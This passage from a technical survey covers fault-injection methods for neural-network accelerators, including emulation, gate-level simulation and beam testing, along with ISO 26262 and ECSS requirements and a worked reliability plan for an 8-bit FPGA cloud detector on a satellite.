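*ENFOR-SA* weakens the survey's main objection to hardware simulation, that it is slow, but only for faults inside the systolic array. Commercial emulators offer more observability than the low grade for platforms suggests, because they let engineers read internal signals while the circuit runs.

The survey cites experiments by Fibich, Obermaisser and Horauer on sixteen AMD Artix-7 and ten Lattice iCE40 FPGAs, in which the results of configuration-memory injection varied with the device and its temperature. This variation has become more important as teams spread campaigns over several boards.

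### Which decisions are still open

The early-availability grades suit a team that designs its own hardware. For a team that buys a GPU, the order is quite different.

| Stage | Team designing a chip | Team buying a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a network and number format | Application-level | Application-level, instruction-level or beam test |
| Designing the accelerator | RTL, combined with software | Does not apply |
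| Prototyping | FPGA emulation, gate-level simulation | Instruction-level, on the compiled network |
| Integrating | Emulator running the product's software | Instruction-level, on the complete application |
| Qualifying | Beam test of the finished chip | Beam test of the finished product |

At the first stage, both teams can still switch to another network, use a number format with less range, or clip abnormal values. These changes require some retraining at most. The chip designers have no hardware to test yet, so they should avoid relying on small differences in resilience between networks, which could reverse on the actual hardware.

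Once chip designers have RTL code, they can decide which registers need protection, how wide the accumulators should be and where to put error-correcting codes. In the particle-physics circuit, the preprocessing stage and the network itself failed soonest when each part received flips in proportion to its size, so the team will harden them first. The team could not triplicate the whole circuit because the result would not fit on one FPGA. This ranking of the parts assumes that every signal is equally likely to flip, and checking that would require beam data.

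Gate-level simulation requires a netlist, a list of gates and their connections, which software generates from the RTL code. At this stage designers can still replace individual cells or add redundancy, but a new architecture would delay the project by months. *RESCUE* (2019) reports that fault-injection campaigns late in the design typically run hundreds of thousands of gate-level simulations. In a doctoral thesis on automating this work, Kaja models only the safety-critical components as gates and leaves the rest at RTL.

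A beam test of a custom chip can only happen after the chip is manufactured. *Smart Behavioral Netlist Simulation for SEU* describes this as too late to discover a problem, because the designers then have to correct the netlist and repeat the whole fabrication process. Some problems can be handled more cheaply without changing the chip, for example with a software check or an external circuit that restarts it.

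The GPU buyers can test two candidate GPUs in a beam before choosing one, and use instruction-level injection to compare the convolution algorithms in their software library. Otherwise, they can only add software checks, run inference redundantly, change the GPU's error-correction setting or choose a different GPU. They will probably never see the RTL code, so if the beam test reveals frequent crashes, they may have to work around them without finding the cause.

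### Testing a whole system before the chip exists

Many safety checks run in software. For example, a driver can restart an accelerator that takes too long to respond. Testing such a check requires a processor running the driver and an accelerator that can be made to fail, and chip designers usually have both working together only near the end of a project.

In 2025, Nabil, Saied and colleagues shortened this wait in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* by building only half of the system in hardware detail. They loaded the accelerator's RTL code into an emulator, a machine that runs a circuit description much faster than a simulator can. On an ordinary computer, QEMU, a program that imitates a processor, ran Linux and the accelerator's real driver. A software bridge carried each read or write between QEMU and the emulator.

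To prepare a campaign, the engineers used a safety-analysis tool to list the signals worth corrupting, connected the accelerator to the bridge, installed the drivers and test programs on the virtual processor, and passed the fault list to a control program, which reset the circuit before each injection.

The first test used a controller for a simple serial link, with 82 permanent faults. A checksum on the data caught 48.7 percent of them and a time limit caught 44.0 percent. Together they caught 91.4 percent, so the faults they caught must have overlapped very little. The time limit was designed for faults that block a transfer, and a blocked transfer may never reach the checksum. An accelerator that can both corrupt data and stall probably needs both kinds of check.

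In the second test, NVDLA ran ResNet-18 on small photographs. Nabil and colleagues report an accuracy loss of about 10 percent with one fault and 95 percent with 32 simultaneous faults. We can learn little about soft errors from these figures. The engineers injected faults into signals they chose as critical, some of them data paths up to 512 bits wide, and it is unclear how many bits each fault changed. They also kept each fault in place while the software ran.

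The setup is more valuable than these percentages. It ran inferences about ten times as fast as an emulator that contained the whole system, and it required no changes to the accelerator's code. NVDLA and the added injection logic took up only 0.68 percent of the emulator, which leaves room for much larger designs.

The method can't show what happens when a particle hits the processor, because QEMU doesn't model the processor's circuits. QEMU doesn't reproduce the processor's exact timing either, so the team should retest time limits on the real chip.

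### What safety standards require

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assigns safety requirements to four levels, from ASIL A (the least strict) to ASIL D (the strictest). Its current edition dates from 2018. The part on hardware has covered both custom chips and FPGAs since the first edition (ISO, 2011).

Papers describe ISO 26262's position on fault injection differently. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) says the standard requires extensive fault-injection testing. *Accelerating Transient Fault Injection Campaigns by using Dynamic HDL Slicing* (2020) says only that the standard highly recommends the technique during chip development. *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, which predates the standard's first edition, reports a high recommendation at ASIL C and D for system-level tests of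 safety measures that normal operation doesn't trigger.

Part of the difference may come from confusing the required analysis with the method used to support it. Efody explains in *Whose fault is it?* that the standard requires a rigorous analysis of how transient faults affect safety goals. Fault injection is the obvious way to support that analysis, because faults and circuit states can combine in a practically infinite number of ways.

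Piper, Winter and colleagues found in *On the Effective Use of Fault Injection* that the standard gives very limited guidance on designing and running the experiments, and that most injection methods for automotive software therefore use standard faults such as bit flips. *Fault Injection in the Automotive Standard ISO 26262* proposes injecting faults into an abstract model early in the design, then using the results to choose targets in the finished implementation.

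The standard also uses diagnostic coverage, which is the share of possible faults in the protected hardware that a safety mechanism detects. Most neural-network studies don't report it. A network that masks 95 percent of faults may be very resilient, but if it has no check for the other 5 percent, its diagnostic coverage is zero. To measure coverage, engineers have to run the campaign with the safety mechanism switched on and count how often it raises an alarm.

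The main rules for chip design in European space projects are in *ASIC, FPGA and IP Core engineering* (2023), from ECSS, a standards body that European space agencies and companies run together. Designers must verify a chip's protection against radiation in the RTL code, again in the netlist and again in the physical layout. The standard lists simulated bit flips and netlist inspection as possible methods, so fault injection isn't compulsory. Radiation tests are required only if the customer and supplier agree on them.

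ECSS also requires the verification plan to identify the limits of each method and how the team will compensate for them. It gives the example of an FPGA prototype that differs substantially from the final device. Different people must be responsible for design and verification. ECSS's *Engineering techniques for radiation effects mitigation in ASICs and FPGAs handbook* (2023) gives guidance on the techniques themselves but doesn't set requirements. For the simulations, ESA's *Microelectronics Development Methodology* lists scripts that inject bit flips into RTL code and netlists.

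### A plan for an 8-bit vision network on an FPGA

Suppose a team is building a cloud detector for a satellite. The network uses 8-bit integers, the usual choice in the designs that Antunes and Podobas reviewed, and classifies one image per second. It will run on an accelerator that the team designs for an SRAM-based FPGA. The customer accepts 20 images a day being misclassified because of radiation, and one hang every 30 days. All the rates in this example are invented unless stated otherwise.

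| Step | Method | Result that sends the team back |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the network | Application-level, on the 8-bit model | More than 20 wrong images a day |
| Design the accelerator | RTL simulation | A stall that no monitor detects |
| Build the prototype | Configuration-memory injection | More than 1.7% of flips cause a hang |
| Add the flight software | Configuration-memory injection, with scrubbing on | The software doesn't recover from a hang |
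| Qualify the product | Beam test | More than one hang per 30 days, converted to the rate in orbit |

The team should check the accuracy of the 8-bit model before injecting any faults. In one project that Antunes and Podobas describe, conversion to 8 bits reduced a network's accuracy from 81.1 to 73.7 percent, a larger drop than most single bit flips would cause.

The team then flips bits in the weights. Suppose radiation flips one weight bit a day, the system reloads the weights every 24 hours, and an average flip changes 0.1 percent of the answers. The flip stays in memory for 12 hours on average and affects 43,200 images, so about 43 come out wrong, which is over the limit. Reloading the weights every hour would reduce the number to about two and is much easier than making the network twenty times as tolerant, which would have the same effect.

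During accelerator design, the team tests the systolic array as *ENFOR-SA* does. The controller and data mover need a separate RTL simulation, with monitors between the stages. If a bit flip can stall the accelerator without triggering a monitor, the team adds another monitor before continuing.

The prototype runs on the same type of FPGA as the product, so configuration flips are realistic. Suppose the part of the configuration memory that holds the accelerator has two bit flips a day, or 60 in 30 days. To stay within the limit of one hang in that time, at most 1/60 of the flips, or 1.7 percent, can cause a hang. An accelerator with the 1.12 percent crash rate that Buccellato and colleagues measured on the DPU would hang about every 45 days and pass. At 3 percent, it would hang about every 17 days, and the designers would have to triplicate the controller. If the three copies still fail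 together, the designers can place them in separate regions of the chip, as De Sio and colleagues did.

Wrong answers matter less at this step if the scrubber repairs each upset within ten seconds. Two upsets a day would then affect about ten images, which is within the limit even if all of them are wrong. Scrubbing doesn't necessarily end a hang, because the controller can stay stuck after the circuit has been repaired. The team therefore repeats the injections with the flight software running, to see whether it detects the hang and restarts the accelerator. If it doesn't, the team usually has to change the driver rather than the circuit.

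The beam test covers parts that configuration flips can't reach, such as the processor cores. If the system hangs far more often than predicted from the injections, the team should check those parts first. A fault in the accelerator can still be fixed at this stage by loading a new bitstream onto the FPGA, whereas a custom chip would have to be refabricated. A fault in the processor cores may require an external restart circuit and therefore a new board.

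Later changes don't always require repeating every test. If the team retrains the network but keeps the same layers, it can repeat only the application-level tests and leave the circuit unchanged. If it changes the bitstream, it has to repeat the configuration-memory tests, even if the network is the same.
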